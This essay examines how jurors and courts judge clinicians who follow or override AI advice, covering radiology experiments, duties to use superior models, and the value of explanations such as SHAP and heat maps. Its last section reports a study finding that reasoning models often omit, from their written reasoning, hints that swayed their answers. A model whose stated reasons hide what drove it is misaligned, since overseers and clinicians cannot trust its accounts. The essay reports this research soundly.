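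The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported the share of participants who sided with the patient or the patient's family, in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; false omission rate of 1% disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
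| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; false discovery rate of 50% disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Even without AI, most participants blamed the radiologist. One explanation, from the radiologist Leonard Berlin as quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, is that jurors can see an abnormality on a scan once someone has pointed it out, and they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. An AI flag makes this worse for the radiologist because it comes while there is still time to act.

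The flag raised the share who sided with the patient by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist in the bleed case. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, not significantly different from the result with no AI. In the cancer case, disclosure lowered the figures by only 6 or 7 points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group. The researchers think participants may have thought the two diseases and their outcomes differed in severity.

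It isn't clear why disclosure works. Participants may have reasoned from the error rates. If half of all flags are wrong, dismissing one is easier to excuse, and if only 1% of the AI's all-clears are wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see. Or, as the researchers suggest, a reminder that AI makes mistakes may make people more forgiving of human mistakes.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a very accurate model. Suppose only 5% of its flags are false. If jurors use the number, disclosing it should hurt a radiologist who dismissed a flag. If they only need a reminder that flags can be false, disclosing it should help her. The experiment tested only one value of each rate, so it can't show which explanation is right, and a defence lawyer shouldn't assume that disclosure always helps. The rate also varies widely between products, as the Stockholm comparison showed.

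### One reading or two

The team's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the stroke case again but changed how the radiologist read the scan. In one version, she read it once, already knowing the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag. She found no bleed on any reading.

According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The single-reading figure is close to the 72.9% from the earlier experiment, which is some evidence that the result is stable. The double-reading figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who had no AI, so reading the scan twice roughly cancelled the penalty for contradicting the AI's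 flag.

A possible explanation in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* is that jurors reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The second part is hard to reconcile with the story, because the radiologist in the single-reading case overruled the AI. Participants may instead have thought that she was careless or had never formed an opinion of her own.

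The experiment can't separate the effect of effort from the effect of independence, because the second radiologist both looked more often and looked before seeing the flag. A version with two readings after the flag would show whether effort alone is enough. Schaffernak (2026) provides some separate support for the role of independence, finding that people were more willing to accept AI support when the physician visibly kept control of the decision.

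Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice will have to weigh the time a second reading takes against the lower legal risk. Nobody has yet tested whether two readings also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Why treatment and diagnosis give different results

The two lines of research seem to disagree. A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give nonstandard treatment is judged about as well as one who accepts it, but a radiologist who rejects an AI's flag is judged much more harshly than one whose reading matches the AI's.

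The chemotherapy ratings suggest a reason. Participants gave credit both for following the model and for giving standard care, so a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice still gets credit for the standard care. A radiologist who dismisses a flag has no standard answer to cite in her defence. She can only show that she looked carefully, which may be why a second reading helps her so much.

The radiology experiments included a group with no AI, which the chemotherapy experiments lacked. Tobia and colleagues describe accepting AI advice as a way to reduce liability, but their chemotherapy results would look the same if accepting it made no difference and rejecting it increased liability. In radiology, most of the effect came from increased liability for rejecting the AI. Without disclosure of error rates, agreement with the AI lowered the share of participants siding with the patient by only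 6 percentage points for the bleed and 2 for the cancer, and AuntMinnie did not report either drop as evidence that agreement helped. So a clinician who uses a model may face extra blame for overriding it but gain little protection from agreeing with it.

The experiments measure how people judge overrides that turned out badly, which is only part of what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to override. The researchers needed an injured patient in every version, so every doctor who rejected the model's advice rejected good advice. Real lawsuits have the same bias, since they too require an injury.

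A doctor's risk of losing a case also depends on the chance of harm. Suppose she believes that the model's dose has a 20% chance of injuring her patient and that her own choice has a 5% chance. Suppose also that, after an injury, jurors would find against her 60% of the time if she had rejected the advice, but only 30% of the time if she had followed it. Her risk of losing a case is then 3% if she rejects the advice (5% × 60%) and 6% if she follows it (20% × 30%). If her estimates are right, rejecting the advice is better for both her and her patient.

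In the interview *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, Stremitzer concludes from the 2021 experiment he co-authored that a doctor with strong reasons to think the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, but that one with no firm view about the right treatment should follow it to avoid liability, even when the advice is nonstandard.

### From a survey answer to a verdict

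A doctor who gives standard care against a model's advice may never face a jury, because an American judge can decide the case in her favour before trial if nobody can reasonably dispute that her treatment met the standard of care. The respectable minority doctrine protects her further. The chemotherapy experiments leave out the judge, so they probably exaggerate her risk. They do not overturn the prediction from legal doctrine that standard care is the safest choice. They are more informative about cases in which experts disagree about what the standard of care required, which is often the issue at a malpractice trial.

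The experiments also left out expert witnesses. In a real trial, each side would normally call one, and the two would argue about how far a competent doctor should have trusted the model. We don't know which one jurors would believe. In the bleed case, one statistic about false alarms changed the result by 24 percentage points, so hours of testimony and cross-examination could change it a great deal in either direction.

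Participants answered alone, but jurors have to reach a verdict together, so a modest difference between individuals can become a large one between juries. If 12 jurors formed their first opinions independently, at the rates in the bleed experiment, a majority would start on the patient's side in about 56% of juries if there was no AI and about 92% if the AI had flagged the bleed. Discussion might then strengthen or weaken the majority's view, and the judge's instructions on the law might also change it.

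Peters reports that real jurors tend to give doctors the benefit of the doubt, whereas more than half of Bernstein's participants sided with the patient even when the case involved no AI. The percentages in these experiments therefore don't predict how often patients will win, and the differences between versions of the case are more informative.

Most malpractice claims settle without a trial, so the experiments are less directly relevant to them, but lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the *Nature Health* experiment, told Penn State that hospitals could use results like these when deciding whether to settle a case or which workflow to require.

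None of these experiments varied whether the doctor could understand why the model made its recommendation. Jurors who are told a model's error rate learn how reliable it is, but not why it produced a particular output. It is therefore unknown whether jurors would judge a doctor more harshly for following an unexplained recommendation than an explained one, or whether they would more readily forgive a doctor for overriding an unexplained one. When Buvat and colleagues asked whether it would help doctors to explain their own decisions to follow or reject the advice, Tobia replied that this would need another experiment.

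### The incentive to order another test

Fear of a lawsuit can change what doctors do even if real juries would be more lenient than these participants. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern that radiologists will practise more defensive medicine, ordering extra scans and examinations mainly to protect themselves. Grayson Baird, who worked with Bernstein on both radiology experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

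Evidence that a doctor disagreed with the AI may be easy to find. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of AI's effects on the profession, reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Doctors can't count on jurors to blame someone else. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulator.

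The worry extends beyond radiology. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of general practitioners in the UK, one doctor feared that a patient would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Language models may worsen this problem more than imaging software does, because they can suggest a long list of possible diagnoses and a test for each.

The downside of never overriding a model depends on how many of its alarms are false. If half are false, a radiologist who orders a follow-up for every flag will order one unnecessary follow-up for each bleed she confirms. Unnecessary follow-ups cause patients anxiety, discomfort and delay, and they cost money.

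In the stroke case, a radiologist who delays treatment because of a false alarm could also be sued, but in both of Bernstein's experiments the radiologist had missed an abnormality. His results therefore show that jurors punish a clinician for wrongly dismissing a flag, but not how they would treat one who wrongly followed it.

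## Does a more accurate model create a duty to follow it?

Mock jurors tend to blame a radiologist who overrides a correct AI flag, but their reaction doesn't determine what the law should require. If a model reads brain scans better than radiologists do, an injured patient could argue that any competent radiologist would have followed it. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts will accept this argument and whether patients would be better off if courts did.

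### How a duty could push doctors out

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predict that American malpractice law will require doctors to use diagnostic models once the models are demonstrably better than people, and warn that this could eventually make medicine worse. They count a model as superior if it significantly reduces either false alarms or misses without increasing the other.

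The argument for such a duty starts from how courts treated earlier inventions. In 1910, a court in Washington State declined to treat a failure to take an x-ray as clear negligence, because witnesses said doctors used x-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could support a claim, and by 1961 the duty to x-ray injuries was well established. Models could spread faster than x-ray machines did, because a hospital can send its scans to a computer elsewhere. On this argument, hospitals and insurers will soon insist on using models once the evidence is clear.

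At first, doctors would check the model's output, and hospitals would pay for both the doctors and the model. To save money, hospitals would then give each remaining doctor more cases to check, until the doctor could catch only glaring errors but was still liable for the ones they missed. Once the model alone did as well as the model and a doctor together, using the model alone would meet the standard of care.

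Sundholm, in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, imagines that accepted practice is for doctors to review an image only if a tool called DLeye detects disease. In this scenario, a doctor who never looks at an image that DLeye wrongly cleared has not been negligent. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a real tool, IDx-DR, that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

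The final step is the loss of expertise. Students avoid a specialty with few jobs, so fewer people learn to notice a model's mistakes. Models also learn from images that experts have labelled. A sharper scanner requires a new set, which can't be labelled without those experts. If models also choose treatments, hospital records will contain only the results of the treatments they chose. If a model always picked a mediocre treatment, the records would then contain no evidence that another works better.

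Froomkin and colleagues accept that cost savings could push hospitals to remove doctors even without pressure from malpractice law. Removing them also depends on the model doing as well alone as with a doctor. In the multicentre study of brain bleeds, the AI and the radiologists each caught bleeds that the other had missed, so a hospital that dropped either would have missed more. Where the combination is better, Froomkin and colleagues expect it to become the standard of care, unless it is too expensive.

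Price and colleagues doubt that the process will get that far in the foreseeable future. They argue that the respectable minority doctrine protects doctors who keep to an older practice, even an outdated one. Froomkin and colleagues anticipated this reply. They think the doctrine applies only when experts dispute which practice is better, and would not protect doctors who simply refuse to modernise.

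The dispute may last a long time, because many models reduce one kind of error but increase the other, and so don't meet the definition of superiority. A model that meets it in one hospital may not in another. As long as experts can reasonably disagree about a model, the doctrine should protect doctors who ignore it. The doctrine will help a doctor much less if their only defence is that some colleagues also ignore the evidence.

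### Better than the average doctor

Berz, writing about English law, argues that even a clear advantage in accuracy would not create a duty by itself, because a model that is more accurate than the average doctor may not be more accurate than the doctor being sued. The patient would have to show that the model's advantage held for their own case and against the doctor who treated them, and developers rarely publish the figures needed for this comparison. In one study that Berz cites, groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of doctors on realistic written cases, so the other 15% would, on average, have gained nothing by adopting the models' answers.

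English law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague and doesn't adjust the standard to her own ability. If a model outperforms competent radiologists, an ordinary radiologist therefore can't justify overriding it by saying that nobody has measured her accuracy. She would need evidence that she reads such scans better than the model does.

Berz also points out that judges are reluctant to draw conclusions about one person from population statistics. English courts have hesitated to do so when deciding whether a contraceptive pill caused a woman's cardiovascular injury, or whether a particular exposure to asbestos caused a cancer. But those courts had to decide what had already happened, whereas a doctor choosing a treatment has to act on probabilities. Almost everything she prescribes is based on results in other patients.

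The more persuasive part of the argument is about reasons. A doctor acts reasonably if she has good grounds for trusting a source, and a high average score is poor grounds if she can't tell whether her patient resembles those in the validation study. Berz therefore sets four conditions for a duty to follow a recommendation:

- Regulators have approved the device.
- A body such as NICE has endorsed its use, since individual doctors can't assess a model's design and statistics for themselves.
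- The tool is suitable for this patient and within its intended scope.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the model made this recommendation, for example from a display of the features that influenced it most.

The doctor keeps her discretion unless all four conditions are met. Even then, she may depart from the recommendation, but she has to justify this by something about the patient or a recognised limitation of the tool. This is close to presumptive deference. Berz is similarly strict with a doctor who declines to use an endorsed and transparent tool at all. Acceptable reasons include the tool being unavailable or the patient refusing it, but not unease or a few anecdotes about the tool's failures.

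These conditions have drawbacks. A model that produces only an unexplained flag could never create a duty to follow it, however accurate it was. Waiting for endorsement also means that patients suffer if the endorsing body is slow, the problem Judge Learned Hand identified in the case of the tugs without radios.

### The cost of a precaution

Fifteen years after that case, Hand (1947) expressed reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, a tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L) (B < PL). He held that the barge's owner should have had someone on board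 during working hours in daylight, but left open whether custom might excuse an absence at night. As Berz notes, the formula isn't part of English law, though it makes explicit the balancing that English judges already do without numbers.

In the stroke case, suppose the radiologist sees no bleed but the model flags one. The precaution is to withhold t-PA until a second radiologist has looked at the scan. Suppose giving t-PA to a patient with a bleed does $500,000 of harm, the second reading costs $25,000 on average (mostly because delay harms patients who have a clot), and the second radiologist is always right. These amounts are invented, but the probabilities come from the Stockholm comparison of scans the first radiologist had called clear.

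| Product | Chance of a bleed after a flag (P) | Expected harm avoided (PL) | Burden (B) | Is a second reading required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | 30% to 49% | $150,000 to $245,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| A competitor | 3% to 4% | $15,000 to $20,000 | $25,000 | No |

The break-even point is a 5% chance of a bleed.

The table suggests that this kind of calculation is possible even when a model is opaque. The researchers didn't need to understand Aidoc's model to produce an estimate, because they could count its errors from the outside. The estimate is very rough, but the answer is the same at both ends of the range. Berz thinks the calculation "stalls" because nobody can estimate the risk in an individual case without access to the model's data, design or calibration. But Hand had no statistics on how often barges break loose, and Berz accepts that the law doesn't require precise figures.

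Uncertainty matters when the range includes the break-even point. If a hospital knew only that the chance of a bleed after a flag was between 2% and 20%, the expected harm would be between $10,000 and $100,000, and competent radiologists could reasonably disagree about the second reading. A court could still use a best estimate, but the patient has to prove that the radiologist was careless, so a range this wide would often defeat the claim. Sundholm describes a similar difficulty in lawsuits against developers. If a model keeps changing after its release and nobody can foresee its risks, an injured patient will struggle to prove that a safer design would have been worth the cost.

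Berz's objection is therefore sound for untested models and for patients unlike those in the validation study, since the overall error rate is a poor guide for such patients. It is too strong for a well-tested model used on the kind of patient it was tested on.

### Patients whom the average leaves out

Berz also objects to relying on averages because a model may help most patients but do worse for those who were scarce in its training data, such as racial minorities and people with rare conditions, so that "the few are sacrificed for the many".

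Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a group that the model rarely saw in training.

| | Cases found among the other 900 | Cases found in the group of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 |
| Model | 828 (92%) | 70 (70%) | 898 |

Following the model for everyone finds 98 more cases overall than following the doctors, but misses ten more in the smaller group. If the hospital knows this, it can find even more cases, 908 in total, by following the model for the 900 and the doctors for the 100. A known weakness is a reason to make an exception for the patients it affects, not to drop the duty for everyone else.

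The model should also be compared with doctors within the group. If doctors found only 60 of the 100 cases, following the model would help these patients too, even though it does worse for them than for everyone else. Often nobody knows either figure. A lack of data about the model doesn't show that doctors' unaided judgement is safer, because doctors may have seen few patients from the group.

Ignorance about a model may still be more dangerous than ignorance about doctors. A model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a second doctor may catch what the first one missed. As Froomkin and colleagues explain, these patterns of error are hard to find because someone outside the system first has to think of which group to check, and missed diagnoses can take years to come to light. But a hospital that suspects a problem can run the model on thousands of old scans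 and count its errors, which it can't easily do with each of its doctors.

Berz argues that informed consent may require a doctor to tell a patient when a model is known to perform worse for the patient's group, but may not require disclosure when the model simply hasn't been validated in that group. A duty to follow a model could work similarly. Evidence that the model does worse than doctors in a group would remove the duty for those patients, while a lack of evidence would only make an override easier to justify.

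### When courts have acted before the profession

The prediction that courts will demand better models assumes they are willing to require something most doctors don't yet do. The clearest example of a court doing so is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), decided by Washington's Supreme Court. Barbara Helling had been seeing two ophthalmologists since 1959, first for short sight and later for irritation from her contact lenses. In 1968, one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had already lost almost all her peripheral vision.

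Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease, compared with 2% to 3% of older patients. The court held the doctors negligent anyway, since the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap. The opinion contains no calculation, but Hand's formula could justify the result. If we value the loss of sight at $1 million, a risk of one in 25,000 is an expected loss of $40 per patient. The test is worth giving if early treatment prevents the damage and if testing, including follow-up of false alarms, costs less than $40 per patient.

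Three judges agreed that Helling should win but thought it illogical to call doctors unreasonable when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. They thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Froomkin and colleagues see the case as an early example of how courts will rule, but they also report that it was widely criticised and that no other court followed it directly, so it is weak support for their prediction.

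In other cases, judges have chosen between practices that already existed. Some tugs carried radios in 1928, and Hand agreed with their owners and called the others "too slack". In *Marriott*, the English head-injury case, sending the patient back to hospital was a familiar precaution, and the court rejected the reason for not taking it.

New medical devices have also become compulsory because the profession endorsed them. Automated defibrillators, which restart the heart with an electric shock, became the standard of care for American first responders in 1988, when a working group of the American Heart Association approved them. The first articles on their clinical use had appeared only a decade earlier. This fits Berz's account better than an account in which courts lead.

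Courts can also commit to a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. According to Froomkin and colleagues, later studies undermined these predictions, but malpractice verdicts based on the technology continued.

### Consulting a model and obeying it

The court in *Helling* required the doctors to perform a test, and an abnormal result would have led to more tests before any treatment. A duty to consult a model similarly requires the doctor to run it and take proper account of the output, but not to follow its recommendation.

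Consulting is usually much less burdensome than obeying, so Hand's formula supports it at a lower probability of harm. In the stroke example, a flag justifies a second reading if the chance of a bleed is above 5%. Obeying the flag would mean withholding t-PA altogether, which we can suppose does $150,000 worth of harm to a patient who has a clot and no bleed. If no second radiologist were available, obeying would be better than ignoring the flag only if the chance of a bleed were above about 23%. The chance is higher than that when Aidoc flags a scan, but obeying would still do $76,500 to $105,000 of expected harm, compared with $25,000 for a second reading. Even a flag that is right nearly half the time may therefore create a duty to check it but not to obey it.

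Neither side of the debate defends a duty to follow the model blindly. Berz expects doctors to engage with a validated model's advice and question it where appropriate. Froomkin and colleagues say that doctors who believe the model is wrong have a duty to step in. They worry that few will dare to, because overriding a model with a better record than their own would carry a "terrible malpractice risk".

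They consider a rule under which a doctor must consult the model but is liable for overriding it only if she was grossly negligent. This would remove much of the fear of liability, but doctors might then override too freely, and some patients would miss out on a correct diagnosis. They prefer to define the standard of care as a model plus meaningful review by a human doctor. Under this standard, a patient could not win merely by showing that the doctor had rejected the model's output. A doctor accused of a bad override would have to show that her decision was appropriate, as in any other malpractice case.

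This rule would also keep enough specialists in work to catch errors and label new data. However, hospitals would have to pay for both the doctor and the model, which could make care unaffordable for some patients, and courts would have to decide what counts as "meaningful" review. In the stroke case, a radiologist who never opened the model's output would clearly fail the standard. One who re-examined the flagged region, concluded that it was a calcified fold of membrane and recorded why might well have met it, even if the patient turned out to have a bleed.

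## Can a clinician reasonably rely on a recommendation that cannot be explained?

A radiologist who overrides an AI flag because the bright region is a calcified fold of membrane can write that reason down, but the flag often comes without one. Under Berz's four conditions, an unexplained flag can't create a duty to follow it, though a doctor may still be free to rely on it. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing that the source is usually right is enough to justify relying on it.

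### Aspirin, lithium and the case for reliability

Doctors have used lithium without understanding how it works, and they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used both examples to argue that what matters most about a medical AI model is whether tests show that it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his conclusion that, without evidence of some compensating benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Suppose a hospital can buy either an opaque model that catches 90 of every 100 brain bleeds or a simpler one that catches 85 using rules a radiologist can read. If both raise the same number of false alarms, choosing the simpler model means missing five more bleeds in every 100.

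Explanations can also mislead. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Doctors can't always explain their own judgements either. People are often wrong about why they decided something, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations.

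Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a clinician is justified in believing a model's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a model that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right without knowing how the model arrived at it. A good track record is only one of four signs of reliability:

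- Developers have checked the model against known solutions and real data.
- Tests of robustness suggest that its results aren't an accident of how someone built it.
- It has a history of successful use.
- Experts in the field have evaluated it.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, uses a 2016 study to show why accuracy alone is not enough. Two computer scientists trained a model on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, so the original model had found some real pattern in the photos. But that pattern did not justify believing that a man was a criminal because of the curve of his mouth. Durán calls a model reliable if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, and a high score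 on one set of photos is weak evidence of that.

This makes the theory more plausible, but it also brings back some of the demand for reasons. Experts who reject the face model do so partly because its basis makes no sense. Durán and Jongsma describe transparency as necessary but not sufficient for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, yet they also say their theory doesn't require it. These claims are consistent only if specialists examine the model's workings before a hospital adopts it, and the doctor then relies on their judgement. The remaining dispute is about whether she also needs a reason for the individual recommendation.

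### What a reason adds at the bedside

The comparison with lithium is imperfect. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows why she is prescribing it to this patient. The patient has bipolar disorder, and trials have shown that lithium helps people with that condition. When an opaque model makes a diagnosis, she doesn't know why that diagnosis applies to her patient.

A blood test is a closer comparison, since doctors act on laboratory results without following the chemistry. But they know what can make a result wrong. If red cells burst in the tube, for example, the potassium reading will be too high. Doctors seldom know the equivalent sources of error for an AI model. Berz adds that a doctor who knows little about a drug's trials can still trust that it met clear standards of safety and efficacy, whereas approval of an AI device doesn't yet give the same assurance.

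An explanation can show a clinician that a model doesn't fit her patient. Suppose a model estimates a 72% risk that a lump is malignant, and its explanation lists the lump's rapid growth as the largest contributor. If the clinician knows that a recent biopsy caused bleeding into the lump, which could explain the growth, she can give the estimate less weight. Without the explanation, she would still know about the bleeding, but not whether it had affected the estimate.

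Patients may want reasons too, but Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor needs to explain what the options would mean for the patient, which she can do without explaining the algorithm. They imagine a model that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction, so explaining it wouldn't settle their disagreement. On this view, a reliable result justifies a belief but doesn't by itself justify a treatment, which is an argument against full deference even to a model that is never wrong about the diagnosis.

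After an injury, a doctor has to account for her decision, and Berz insists that she must be able to do so in terms other people can understand. She can cite the model's reliability: "When this product flags a scan I have called clear, there is a bleed at least 30% of the time, so I asked for a second reading." But she also needs evidence of what the model recommended and how she responded. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), the English Court of Appeal took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments. Berz thinks courts could make similar inferences against a hospital that keeps no record of a model's outputs. Such records are more important when the model is opaque, and a hospital can still keep them.

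Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard base a different argument for explanations on how clinicians behave. They cite evidence that people are more likely to reject a good algorithm when they find it opaque. Suppose radiologists act on 70% of the correct flags from the opaque model that catches 90 of 100 bleeds, and on 80% of those from the readable model that catches 85. They would then act on 63 bleeds with the opaque model and 68 with the readable one. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models often match opaque ones, especially on structured medical data. Where they do, hospitals can use a readable model without losing accuracy.

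The numbers in this example are invented, and the argument depends on how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. If explanations make clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice as well as right advice, the benefit may disappear.

### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

When a model isn't readable, developers can use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation from the finished model. Three such methods are especially common.

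A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. One way to make one is to calculate how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the output.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula that roughly reproduces the model's outputs for these copies. In Durán's example of a model that diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

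SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model's average estimate of sepsis risk is 10%, but it gives 50% for a patient with low blood pressure and high lactate (often a sign that tissues lack oxygen). SHAP divides the extra 40 percentage points between the two findings. If high lactate alone would raise the estimate to 25% and low blood pressure alone would raise it to 20%, each finding's share is calculated as follows.

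| Finding | Points added if considered first | Points added if considered second | SHAP value (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 15 | 30 | 22.5 |
| Low blood pressure | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Total | | | 40 |

A doctor can't tell from the two SHAP values that 15 of the 40 points appear only when both findings are present. The values also describe the model, not the disease. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, points out that SHAP and LIME don't establish biological mechanisms or causes, so lactate's 22.5 points don't mean that lowering lactate would make the patient safer.

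More seriously, the explanation may not match what the model computed. Hatherley and colleagues, citing critiques by Babic and colleagues and by Ghassemi and colleagues, note that post hoc methods only approximate the original model. LIME's simple formula can give a similar answer to the model's for different reasons, and a doctor who finds those reasons sensible may trust an output that depended on something else. Durán and Jongsma add that the explanation method can itself be opaque, so the doctor has to trust both the method and the model.

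Even an accurate saliency map may not resolve the original disagreement. If it highlights the fold between the halves of the brain, the radiologist knows where to look but not why the model treated that spot as blood rather than calcium. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation of how someone reached a judgement from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is good. The map shows a little of how the model reached its judgement but provides almost no justification for it.

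Explanations may be more useful to people who inspect a model before it is put into use than to the clinicians who use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hundreds of items in patients' records. Inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction may have been accurate in the hospital that supplied the records, but it could fail wherever priests visit more or fewer patients. An engineer who sees this can remove the variable, but a doctor treating a patient may have only a few seconds to notice it.

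### Can clinicians spot a biased model?

In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration encourages developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a review would work in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine cases each of acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). Some cases came with an AI model's ratings, and half the participants also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest x-ray that had most influenced the model.

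The researchers built some models to be biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age that is unrelated to pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, participants were right about 73% of the time without AI. The other figures in this table are calculated from the changes that the university and Healthcare Dive reported.

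| Model | Accuracy without a heat map | Accuracy with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 77% |
| Biased | 62% | 64% |

The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of them, which could be due to chance. Jabbour suggested that a clinician has to understand both what the heat map is communicating and the explanation itself. With only nine cases, participants also had little chance to notice that a model kept highlighting bones, though a radiologist who used the same product every day might. Still, these were the sort of obvious errors that explanations are supposed to reveal, and the heat maps did little to offset them.

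Other experiments are somewhat more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, which varied whether the advice was right, explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or the clinician was short of time. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the correctness of the advice and clinicians' existing attitude to AI had more consistent effects than explanations.

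The 2026 review of clinical explanations found that they change how much clinicians rely on advice more consistently than they change how well clinicians tell good advice from bad. Together with the evidence above, this weakens the claim that a doctor can safely rely on a model because it provides explanations. A good explanation may still help with a particular task, but a hospital would have to test it with deliberately wrong advice to find out.

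### Do a language model's written reasons count?

A language model's written rationale looks much more like a consultant's advice than a heat map does, even though it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* distinguishes two kinds of written explanation. On a hard problem, a model may need to write out the steps to find the answer, so the text is part of the computation. On an easier one, such as recognising an obvious abnormality on an x-ray, the model may write an explanation only because its training encouraged this, and it could have reached the same answer without the text. A doctor reading a fluent explanation can't easily tell which kind it is.

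Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These weren't clinical cases, and both models are now old, so the percentages won't carry over to a current medical system. But a similar omission could occur in medicine if a referring doctor's note saying "probably migraine" swayed the model and its explanation discussed only the symptoms.

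Unfaithful reasons can still be useful, because a doctor can check them as arguments. Suppose a language model advises against t-PA because the patient takes a blood thinner. The doctor can look up the prescription and the guideline. If both support the advice, she has a justification for withholding t-PA, whatever produced the model's answer. In Hatherley and colleagues' terms, the model's text provides a justification for the advice but not an explanation of how the model reached it. Heat maps rarely provide such a justification.

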